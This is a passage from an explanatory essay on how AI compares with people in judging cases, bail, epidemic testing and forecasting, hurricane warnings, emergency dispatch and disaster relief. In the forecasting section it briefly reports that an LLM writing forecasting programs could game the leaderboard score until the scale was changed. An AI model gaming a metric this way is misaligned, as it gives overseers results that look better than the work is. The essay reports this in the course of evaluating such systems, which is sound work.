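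Posner doesn't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Like GPT-5, law students apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Legislatures write rules knowing that judges will relax them in cases nobody foresaw, so a system that always applies them strictly may reach results the legislature would have rejected. LLMs learn law largely from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out the real ones.

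There is also a good case for strictness. Favoring one party out of sympathy harms the other, and people can plan better when they know that courts will apply the law as written. If a legislature deliberately chose a firm rule, a judge who bends it replaces the legislature's aim with a personal one. The experiments can't settle how far judges should depart from the law, because they don't measure whether the judges' departures led to fairer results. But few people would defend misreading the facts or applying the wrong law by mistake, and GPT-5 made fewer of these errors than the judges did.

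Both experiments used a single scenario in which the researchers knew what the law required. Real cases often depend on the meaning of an unclear word. One US appeals judge, for example, asked an LLM whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on how ordinary speakers would understand legal texts and found their answers unstable and poorly matched to human judgments. A model that applies clear rules perfectly can therefore still be unreliable at interpreting unclear ones.

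Newer models may well fix the instability, but that wouldn't answer the objection in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that producing words on a page isn't enough to interpret the law legitimately. Posner notes that an LLM's stated reasons also may not be what produced its decision. The same is often true of human judges, but they work within a hierarchy of courts and answer to other people for the result.

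### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is the measure on which AI can most easily outperform human judges, because they are so inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate gave similar cases the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Most magistrates followed a simple rule that a small decision tree could reproduce fairly well, but the rules differed between magistrates. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

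A single rule, with or without AI, would remove these differences but also make new mistakes. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any good decision tree. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these cases and traced every one to a form error, charges in another county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. An automated system using that database would have treated such people consistently but often wrongly.

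The same problem affects tests of LLMs on sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every LLM tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This standard is easy to meet. If five judges impose 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months for the same crime, the average is 24 months and their sentences differ from it by an average of 7.2 months. A model that always answers 28 months differs by only 4, but nobody has shown that 24 months is right. The researchers acknowledge that the correct sentence is unknown and call the average a conservative benchmark. It is a reasonable test of disparity between judges, but it can't reveal a mistake that most judges share.

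### Systems already in use

Courts have mostly given AI clerical work. Brazil's Supreme Court developed a tool called Victor to sort appeals by legal theme, and some Chinese courts have software that warns a judge when a draft sentence differs from those in similar cases. Estonia doesn't have a robot judge, despite many news stories about one. Its justice ministry said in 2022 that it wasn't developing one and was looking at automating procedural steps, such as orders to pay.

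Private arbitration has gone further, because the parties can agree to the procedure in advance. The American Arbitration Association introduced its AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it takes effect, so the system works at the approval level. Such systems could make decisions much faster and cheaper. An arbitration body could test the quality of those decisions by giving the same files to its AI and to several human arbitrators, then having other arbitrators grade the awards without knowing who wrote them.

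Speed alone is a poor measure of court automation. AI also makes it cheaper to file a case, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that courts are receiving more filings with citations made up by AI. A court could therefore process each document faster while its queue gets longer. A fair test of caseload software would compare waiting times and misrouted cases in similar courts with and without it. Routing cases is suitable work to delegate to AI because staff can usually move a misfiled appeal before the error does much harm.

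The strongest evidence that AI outperforms judges is in prediction, measured by how many released defendants miss court or are arrested again at a given release rate. This supports using a well-calibrated algorithm to rank defendants by risk. The legislature should still decide how to weigh jailing an innocent person against a missed court date or a new crime, since the cutoff for release depends on it. When deciding written cases, LLMs have applied clear rules more consistently than judges. No one has yet shown that they do better in contested trials, where witnesses may lie and the judge has to decide whom to believe.

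## Field results in epidemic response

In the summer of 2020, Greece let an algorithm decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Its choices took effect without anyone having to approve them, whereas the risk scores in the court studies were only advice to judges.

Besides testing, health authorities forecast how a disease will spread and order restrictions such as school closures. Anyone can check a forecast against hospital admissions a few weeks later. An allocation of tests or vaccines is harder to judge because nobody sees directly what a different allocation would have achieved, although people mostly agree on its aim. Restrictions have the same problem, and people often disagree about their aim as well.

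### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece received travel forms from about 42,000 households a day during August and September, and could test roughly one in six. It first planned to pick travellers at random, but instead used Eva, a reinforcement-learning system that ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Eva was much closer to a glass-box system than to an LLM. Its designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* as a combination of fairly simple statistical methods that staff could inspect.

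One member of each household filled in the form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the country and region of origin, age group, gender, and the date and place of entry. The form left out occupation, which might have improved the predictions but seemed too invasive.

Eva then estimated how common infection was among each type of traveller. It started with one type per country and, once a week, split off any region whose travellers tested positive notably more often. Age and gender never helped, probably because the form described only one person per household. The estimates used only the previous 14 days of test results, since older results could be misleading once an outbreak was growing.

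Only about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive, so the raw rates were very noisy. Eva pulled each rate towards the average for countries under the same travel rules. For a type with $P$ positives in $n$ tests, the estimate was

$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha + P}{\alpha + \beta + n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like positive and negative tests borrowed from those other countries. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 499$. A type with one positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but Eva would estimate 0.36%. A type with 50 positives in 5,000 tests has a raw rate of 1%, and Eva would estimate 0.93%, because it now has plenty of data of its own.

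Just after midnight, Eva allocated the day's tests, about 5,300 on average, within a fixed limit for each port. It scored each passenger type, with higher scores for higher estimated infection rates and for more uncertain estimates. Eva gave a test to the type with the highest score, at whichever port had the most tests left, to keep tests available for rarer types at ports with few. It then updated that type's score and repeated the process until it ran out of tests or passengers.

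Results took up to two days to arrive, which would have made this procedure fail. Until new results came in, the type with the top score would have kept it and been assigned test after test. Eva avoided this by treating each assigned test as if it had already returned an average result. For a type with an estimated rate of 0.5%, it added 0.005 of a positive and 0.995 of a negative. This left the estimate at 0.5% but reduced the uncertainty, so the type's score fell and other types could be selected. Eva did the same for tests still at the laboratory.

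### Why test travellers who are probably safe?

Some of Eva's tests went to types with moderate but very uncertain infection rates, and the designers had to explain to officials why these tests weren't wasted. Any system that learns from its own decisions must choose between exploitation, which here means testing groups already known to be risky, and exploration, testing other groups to find out whether their risk has changed.

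Suppose a port has 1,000 tests a day and two groups of 5,000 arrivals, with infection rates of 0.4% and 0.1%. If the riskier group gets every test, the port finds 4 infections a day on average. Moving 100 tests to the other group lowers this to 3.7.

Now the second group's rate rises to 0.8%. Forty of its members arrive infected each day, and a port that tests only the first group misses all of them. It still finds its usual 4 infections a day, so its results give no sign that moving the tests to the second group would find 8. A port that kept 100 daily tests in the second group would find an average of 5.6 positives there in a week, up from 0.7. The chance of finding three or more in a week would be about 92%, compared with 3% if the rate had not changed, so officials would probably notice within days of the results coming in.

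Bastani and colleagues adjusted Eva so that every traveller type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests per fortnight. They considered this roughly enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. The check is still fairly coarse, because a type with a rate of 0.5% would produce at most one positive in 500 tests about 29% of the time.

### What other policies would have found

To judge Eva, the researchers had to estimate how many infections a different policy would have caught, often among travellers Eva hadn't tested. They used off-policy evaluation, which reweights the results of one policy to estimate those of another.

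Suppose Eva tested half of a small, high-risk group and found 50 infections, and tested a tenth of a group three times as large and found 10. The same number of tests given at random would have covered about 20% of each group. That is 0.4 times Eva's coverage of the high-risk group, so each infection found there counts as 0.4, for a total of 20. It is twice Eva's coverage of the larger group, so each infection found there counts as 2, which also gives 20. Random testing would therefore have found about 40 infections, compared with Eva's 60.

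The method works only if every group had some chance of being tested. Exploration ensured this, so it made the evaluation possible as well as improving the testing. Bail researchers have no comparable data on defendants whom every judge jails, because none of them are released.

The table combines these estimates with the random-testing figures from a later chapter by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. Each alternative has the same number of tests at each port.

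| Alternative policy | Share of Eva's cases found, 6 August to 1 October | Share found in October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 73.5% (±11.0) |
| Targeting by cases per capita in the country of origin | 69.0% (±9.4) | 91.5% (±11.7) |
| Targeting by deaths per capita | 72.7% (±10.6) | 88.8% (±10.5) |
| Targeting by share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 87.1% (±10.4) |

In peak season, random testing would have needed 85% more tests to find as many infections as Eva did. Eva's advantage shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them. By then its lead over the country-based policies was little more than one standard deviation, so that lead could be due to chance.

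Country statistics did poorly mainly because they didn't represent travellers. The tourists who flew to Greece in 2020 were probably younger, richer and less cautious than the people tested at home. Reported cases also lagged behind infections among travellers, most often by nine days. Bastani and colleagues trained models on two weeks of public figures to identify countries whose travellers had infection rates above 0.5%. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, where random guessing scores 0.5. However, the test used Eva's own noisy estimates as the true rates, which would lower any model's score.

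None of the alternatives compared with Eva used Greece's own border results. A much simpler rule that sent most tests to places with recent positives and spread the rest evenly might have achieved a good part of the gain. Eva's results are therefore better evidence for the value of fast feedback from the right population than for its particular algorithm. The evaluation also counts infections found at the border, not illness prevented in Greece.

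### What officials still decided

Eva had autonomy only over which travellers to test. The General Secretariat of Public Health set each port's testing budget, and a national committee of experts approved testing samples in pools of five but rejected larger pools and rapid tests. The designers also met officials twice a week. A single mistake had small consequences, because a traveller selected unnecessarily lost a day or two in isolation and a bad allocation could be changed the next night.

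Eva only advised on travel rules. If infections among travellers from a country looked high, it could suggest "grey-listing" the country, which required its travellers to test negative before arrival. The COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decision and grey-listed ten countries that summer. Grey-listing cut travel from a country by about 39%, because tests were expensive and hard to get. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva caught in peak season.

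In theory, the designers could have calculated the best cut-off for grey-listing, but they would have needed to know how many lost tourists an avoided infection was worth, and officials didn't want to state a figure. Officials typically discussed grey-listing a country when its rate reached 0.5%, but they remained free to consider other factors. This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treated similar countries alike.

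### Forecasts written by AI

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from people's searches, is an early cautionary example in epidemic forecasting. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the 2012–13 season its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was roughly double the official figure, probably because news coverage had prompted healthy people to search for symptoms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

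The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has built a much better way to test forecasters. Since the 2013–14 season, teams have submitted weekly flu forecasts to its FluSight hub, and the CDC combines them into an ensemble. Similar hubs cover COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, but the ensemble ranked near the top every year. Only six of 23 individual models beat a simple baseline in 2021–22, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

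AI has now matched the CDC's forecasting ensemble in a live test. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write forecasting programs, score them, and keep modifying the promising ones. They combined the resulting models into an ensemble and submitted forecasts throughout the 2025–26 season, before anyone knew the outcomes. The AI-written ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. Google Research (2026), where the project is based, reports that the forecasts covered every state up to four weeks ahead and ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19.

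The leaderboards use the Weighted Interval Score, which rewards forecasters for giving narrow ranges but penalises them heavily when the outcome falls outside. If a range from $l$ to $u$ should miss the outcome with probability $q$, its penalty is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{q} \times (\text{distance by which the outcome misses the range}).$$

For an 80% range of 100 to 200 admissions, the penalty is 100 if there are 150 admissions and $100 + 10 \times 30 = 400$ if there are 230. The full score is a weighted average of the penalties for several ranges and the error of the central estimate, and lower is better. Google's ranking uses the logarithms of the counts, so predicting 40 admissions instead of 20 is penalised about as much as predicting 4,000 instead of 2,000. Martinson and colleagues found that optimising on this scale also stopped the AI from gaming the score. With raw counts, a program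 could presumably score well by concentrating on a few big states.

Live testing matters because forecasters working with past data have an unfair advantage. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), for example, an AI model rivalled the FluSight ensemble over two past seasons, but it used corrected figures that the original forecasters didn't have. The 2025–26 season was also demanding, with the second-highest peak flu hospitalisation rate since 2010–11, according to the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026).

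"Matched or outperformed" means parity or better over one season, not a large lead. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is a co-author of the paper, although others can check the flu submissions in the CDC's public archive. RSV has no public leaderboard and a weaker baseline. Only four groups contributed admissions forecasts in one week of the CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*. Google's flu model was also one of 37 in the CDC's flu ensemble, so it was partly being compared with itself.

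Forecasts are still least reliable when an outbreak is changing quickly, which is when officials most need them. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that accuracy had fallen during rapid changes that season. Its ensemble forecast for the last week of February ranged from 4,100 to 24,000 admissions. Forecasting programs also cannot fix incomplete reporting. In 26 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week.

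AI-written models could also make forecasts too similar. If $n$ models have equally large errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging ten models cuts the variance by 90% if they are independent, but by only 18% if their correlation is 0.8. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) therefore argues for choosing models partly for their independence. Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse, but if most teams came to rely on the same LLM, the hubs could lose some of the variety that makes them accurate.

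AI may also help to spot outbreaks early. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an LLM-based warning system that weighs evidence and chooses among forecasting models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the system used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four and detected the rise before the official outbreak notice. One success doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. An agency that monitored 100 diseases every week with a 1% false-alarm rate would investigate about 52 nonexistent outbreaks a year.

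### From a forecast to a school closure

Suppose 900 people in a city are forecast to need a hospital bed in three weeks, and the city has 800 beds. Even if the forecast is right, officials still don't know whether closing schools would prevent a shortage. A closure that reduces admissions by 5% leaves 855 patients, which is still too many, while one that reduces them by 15% leaves 765. Past closures are a poor guide to which is more likely, because schools tended to close when cases were rising, other rules were changing and worried people were already staying at home. If officials close the schools and admissions fall as a result, the forecast of 900 will be too high and will score badly for accuracy.

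Better models of behaviour could narrow this uncertainty. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), LLMs simulated how people change their contacts as an epidemic develops. This reduced forecast errors two to four weeks ahead by 46% to 54%, compared with the same epidemic model with contacts held fixed. But the test compared forecasts with what happened, so it doesn't show that the model can predict what would have happened under a different rule.

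Suppose officials somehow learn that the effect is 15%, which keeps 135 people out of hospital, and that 100,000 children would each miss three weeks of school. That is about 2,200 weeks of school missed for each admission avoided. An older person with weak lungs and a parent who can't work from home may reasonably disagree about whether this is worth it, so someone has to choose how much weight to give each outcome, as with inflation and unemployment.

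AI systems that choose restrictions seem to have been tested only in simulation so far. In *EpiWorld* (2026), LLM agents choose interventions in simulated epidemics, mainly to reduce hospitalisations. For a simulation based on the Omicron wave in the United States, the paper reports that hospitalisations fell by 46.0% with a basic agent and 59.3% with one that revises its own skills. Whether these results improve on the policy that governments actually followed depends on the baseline. The simulated wave produces 1,544 hospitalisations per 100,000 people over eight weeks with no intervention and 406 under the historical policy. A 59.3% reduction from no intervention would leave 628, which is worse than the historical policy, while the same reduction from the historical policy would leave 165.

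Even the better of those results wouldn't show that the agent should have been in charge. An agent can nearly always lower hospitalisations by closing more places for longer, so its score means little unless it also counts the harm from each closure. Simulated results also depend on people obeying the closures, and in a real epidemic many parents and shopkeepers might not.

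## Field results in disaster warning and relief

Officials usually have weeks to act on an epidemic forecast, but about five days to act on a hurricane forecast. They then face a night of emergency calls and months of relief work. AI is now very good at predicting where a storm will go. There is weaker evidence that it does well at the later steps, where several agencies have to act on the forecast together.

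### Five days before landfall

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its strongest sustained wind) every six hours, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters compare many computer models. Conventional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from past weather how storms tend to develop. People still write the official forecast, using AI output only as guidance. The National Weather Service describes 2025 as a season of experimentation, in which the centre tested AI tools before relying on them.

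*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 forecasts with what the storms did. The table gives average errors, in nautical miles for track (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km) and in knots for wind. All forecasts within a column cover the same cases.

| Source of forecast | Atlantic track, 3 days | Atlantic track, 5 days | Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | Atlantic wind, 3 days | Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days |
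|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| Weighted blend of models (HCCA) | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| US regional hurricane model | 107.1 | 180.2 | 85.4 | 163.1 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| European global model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
| US global model (GFS) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
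| Simple statistical rule | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 | 31.0 | 19.3 |

DeepMind's track error in the Atlantic three days ahead was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the GFS. Five days ahead, the official forecast was slightly better. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind clearly led on track but did worse than the forecasters on wind.

Forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions while writing the official forecast, so it isn't a purely human baseline. Their track forecasts would often have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's, but they had only just started using it. The sample is also limited. The three-day Atlantic figures cover 103 forecasts of at most 11 storms, and because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same error, they amount to fewer than 103 independent forecasts.

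Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning. Whether that holds depends on which forecast the model is compared with. In the 2025 Atlantic figures, a DeepMind track forecast made 72 hours ahead was about as accurate as a GFS forecast made 38 hours ahead, a gain of about 34 hours. The official forecast, which the public already received, reached the same accuracy 63 hours ahead, so the gain over it was about nine hours. In the eastern Pacific, the gain for forecasts made four days ahead was about 20 hours.

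The centre published its 2025 figures in March 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief there, has compiled preliminary figures for 2026 during the season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% below the official forecast's at five days, while its wind errors were about the same. The model blend in the table had the best wind forecasts.

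Hurricane Isaias then hit Florida in October, coming ashore at Destin, in the western Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to that area from the start, while conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis of the storm's timing by the weather company HurriLab. Three days out, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and US physics-based models were at least 24 hours too late. An emergency manager relying on those two models would have had at least a day less to prepare than expected. But Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and a model can do well on one storm by chance.

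In a larger test, Brian Tang's group at the University at Albany checked DeepMind's model against 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), summarises the results. The model beat the US government's hurricane model at every range from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It predicted rapid strengthening as reliably as existing tools, with fewer false alarms. However, it tended to underestimate how strong a storm could get, its accuracy varied between oceans, and its ranges of possible outcomes were too narrow.

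These results don't extend to every AI model. Local 10 reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but predicted intensity less accurately than simple climatology. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms.

AI has also improved flood forecasts, especially for rivers without gauges. In *Nature* in 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google described a neural network that predicted extreme river floods up to five days ahead. Its forecasts were at least as reliable as the same-day estimates of the leading global system, run by the European Union's Copernicus programme. The test covered river floods, which often build over days. A flash flood can fill a dry ravine in an hour or two, leaving agencies very little time to coordinate.

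### Sending the warning

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain in Valencia at 7:36 in the morning. The regional government didn't send an alert to mobile phones until 8:11 in the evening, after water had already swept through many towns. About 230 people died in the province. An investigating judge found in 2025 that the alert came too late and that its content was wrong. It told people to avoid travelling, which didn't help those in ground-floor flats who needed to go upstairs.

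The delay came from a gap in reports on the river's flow, not from a bad rain forecast. In the afternoon, the national authority that monitors the rivers emailed the region that the flow in the Poyo ravine was falling. Its next email about the ravine came about two and a half hours later, at 6:43 p.m., when the flow was already enormous. An alarm set to go off when the gauge reached a fixed level could have closed most of that gap without AI. AI could have worked out which streets would flood and drafted a message telling people there to go upstairs, but someone would still have had to send it.

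Los Angeles had the opposite problem on 9 January 2025, when an evacuation warning meant for one area near a new wildfire went to nearly 10 million people. Congressman Robert Garcia's office reported that county staff had marked the correct area, but the location data failed to upload, probably because of a network fault. The software then sent the warning to the whole county. A system that refused to send an alert without a valid area would have prevented this. Two nights earlier, many residents of west Altadena did not receive an evacuation order until around 3:30 a.m., about nine hours after the Eaton Fire started. Almost all of those killed in the fire were in west Altadena.

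What happened in Valencia and Altadena supports giving software more authority to send alerts, but the countywide mistake is a reason to limit that authority strictly. Some governments already allow fully automatic earthquake alerts, because waiting for an official's approval would use up the few seconds of warning. Floods and fires usually leave minutes or hours to act, so the case for removing people altogether is weaker.

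An LLM could in principle read all the forecast products and choose the alert level. In *CyPortQA*, Kuai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this for US ports, using 2,917 situations from 90 storms between 2015 and 2023. As a storm approaches, the Coast Guard sets one of four port conditions, which restrict ships and cargo work, from Whiskey (the least strict) to Zulu (the strictest). The researchers gave seven models the maps, wind tables and advisories available at the time and asked which condition applied. The models had no authority over real ports. The table shows the five best performers.

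| Model | Correct level | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 | 29% | 61% | 5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 22% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22% | 58% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21% | 62% | 17% |

Choosing among the four levels at random would be right 25% of the time, so only two models did better than chance. Most also erred towards too little caution, which is more dangerous if the storm hits. The models were better at reading the forecasts than at acting on them. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 80% of true-or-false questions about location, timing and uncertainty. But most models estimated the time to landfall more accurately 24 hours before the storm than 12 hours before, even though the later forecasts were better. Kuai and colleagues suggest that the models tend to give answers close to 24 hours.

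All of these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The "correct" level is also just the one the Coast Guard chose. A more lasting objection is that the Coast Guard starts with wind-speed thresholds that trigger each condition, then consults the port. If ordinary code can apply the thresholds without mistakes, an LLM is useful only if it improves the consultation, perhaps by spotting that one terminal needs longer to secure its cranes.

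*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) describes an assistant in Tucson, Arizona, that stated there were no active alerts during a flash flood warning, although the National Weather Service had issued two. One incident doesn't give an error rate, but the cause is clear. The assistant had been given only the season and current conditions, and even a very capable model can't report a warning it hasn't received. Developers have to connect the model to the official alerts and have it state when that connection is missing.

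### Ordering an evacuation

Better forecasts help with evacuation, but officials need probabilities more than a single predicted track. Suppose evacuating a stretch of coast costs \$50 million, and would prevent harm valued at \$500 million if the storm hit. If $p$ is the probability of a hit, evacuating is worthwhile when

$$500p > 50,$$

or when $p$ is above 10%. Officials should therefore often evacuate places that the storm will probably miss. Most of the \$500 million is the value of lives, a figure that officials may prefer not to state, as in Greece's decisions on grey-listing.

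The weaknesses that the Albany group found matter a great deal for evacuation decisions. Even a model with the best central track available may give a town at the edge of the storm's possible path a 4% chance of a hit when the true chance is 12%, if its range of possible tracks is too narrow. The town then doesn't evacuate. Similarly, a model that underestimates peak winds leads a town to expect too little damage.

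Forecasts that jump around cause another problem. If successive updates put the risk at 12%, 6% and 13%, a system that followed the 10% rule would order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again within half a day. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, swung back and forth before settling, although their track errors were much lower than the official forecast's. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner.

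The National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent from one update to the next. In Cangialosi and colleagues' figures for 2023 to 2025, its longer-range track forecasts changed less between updates than those of several leading conventional models. Software could also smooth out changes by averaging each new forecast with the last few, but it would then react more slowly to a real turn. Forecasters can try to judge which turns are real, and sometimes they do so very well. The official track forecast issued four days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in 2025 was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, although DeepMind's model did at least as well over the whole storm.

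### Answering emergency calls

During a disaster, dispatchers have to decide which calls are most urgent. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019, well before current LLMs, Stig Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software alerted dispatchers to a randomly chosen half of the suspected arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests when they were alerted and 90.5% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance.

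The software alone detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it. But it raised about 4.6 false alarms for every correct one. A city might accept that on a quiet night and send an ambulance every time, but during a hurricane those ambulances would be needed elsewhere. An automated dispatcher would therefore need a threshold that rises as ambulances run short, and a person would have to decide how far it may rise.

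The trial measured whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, not how quickly help came or whether the patient survived. As in the Dane County bail trial, recommendations did little to improve the decisions of the people who received them.

Positioning ambulances between calls looks more suitable for automation. Nearly everyone wants ambulances to arrive sooner, the response time is known within minutes, and a dispatcher can send a badly placed ambulance back. A city could use AI on randomly chosen shifts and its usual plan on the rest, then compare response times. It should look at the slowest tenth of responses as well as the average, since the easiest way to improve the average is to park ambulances near the busiest streets and neglect the outskirts.

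### Finding the people who need money

The best-known field result on relief comes from Togo during the pandemic. In 2020 the government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) helped it find them in two steps. First, they used machine learning on satellite images and survey data to identify the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). Then they used a phone survey to train a second model to estimate people's spending on daily needs from their patterns of phone use. People who had registered qualified for payments by phone if the model estimated that they spent less than \$1.25 a day. The model's estimate determined who was eligible, within limits that people had set.

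Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors, or poor people the programme missed. The phone method reduced these errors by 4% to 21% compared with the options the government was considering, mostly paying everyone in the poorest areas. It would have increased them by 9% to 35% compared with a complete social register. Togo had no such register, and building one during a pandemic would have been slow, so the fair comparison for 2020 is with the government's other options, though a government that has years to prepare should look at the comparison with a register.

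A later randomised trial found that the payments improved people's food security and mental health. This supports giving cash, but not the model's way of choosing recipients. The researchers could not detect the same improvement from phone data alone. Phone use seems to indicate who is usually poor much better than whose circumstances have just changed. That is a serious weakness after a flood, because a shopkeeper who has just lost everything may look prosperous in last month's phone records. People without a phone don't appear in the data.

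Field reports have a similar bias. Suppose a storm badly damages 20 of 100 villages. Phone masts are down, so only 30% of the badly damaged villages send a report in the first day, compared with 95% of the others. Eighteen villages send no report, and 14 of them are badly damaged. Software that treats a missing report as a sign of little damage would miss 14 of the 20 badly damaged villages. A well-designed system would instead send a helicopter to the silent villages first. Someone still has to fly it, and until it arrives, a better model can only improve the estimate of which silent villages are badly damaged.

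### Getting agencies to work together

A disaster agency rarely has all the information its partners hold. In *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers calls fragmented information a longstanding problem in the United States, where organisations often work in isolation from one another. Connecting every pair of 20 agencies directly takes 190 links, and every software update can break some of them. LLMs may help a lot because they can read a fire department's log and a hospital's spreadsheet without anyone first agreeing on a format, but an agency would still need permission to see another's medical records.

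A RAND study that Daftari cites counted 1,179 AI products with possible uses in emergency management, but found that agencies often lack the funding, staff, technical capacity and purchasing procedures to adopt them. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) considered rebuilding parts of its crisis management system, it estimated that the work would cost \$16 million to \$25 million and take two to three years. It moved the system to an existing commercial service instead.

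Flynn-Nevins also warns that vendors often demonstrate their products on clean data in controlled scenarios. An emergency-operations exercise would be a harder test for an AI agent. Organisers could run the same simulated flood for a team with the agent and a team without it, cut off some of the data halfway through, and feed in a few false reports. They could then count how many trucks each team sent to the wrong place and how long each took to notice the mistakes.

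FEMA has become a weaker partner. Frank (2026), in *GAO*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, warned in an August 2026 report that FEMA risked "critically low staffing levels" in a major disaster. Unnamed officials told the auditors that they were "wandering around in the dark" while waiting for direction. According to Newhouse (2026), in *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*, the agency also has no strategic plan for how many people it needs.

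Staff cuts make AI more attractive because software can sort claims for a short-handed office. They also make AI harder to use well, because software can't inspect a collapsed roof, and an agency that lacks the staff to process claims will also lack the staff to check the software's work.

A better model also cannot supply the money for recovery. *Reimagining Disaster Response in the Age of Chaotic Austerity* (Mears, 2026) reports that more than \$300 billion in federal recovery funds went to states and communities in the two decades after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Since 2025, the money has been scarcer, less predictable and slower to arrive. An AI system could work out in an afternoon which bridges a county should rebuild first, but the county could still wait a year to learn whether it can pay for any of them.

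The hardest obstacle is disagreement about who is in charge. Mears quotes the American formula for disaster recovery, "locally led, state managed, federally supported", which lets each level wait for another. In Valencia, national agencies had the weather warnings and river data, while the regional government had the power to send the alert. Each side later blamed the other, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't have settled which of them was responsible for acting.

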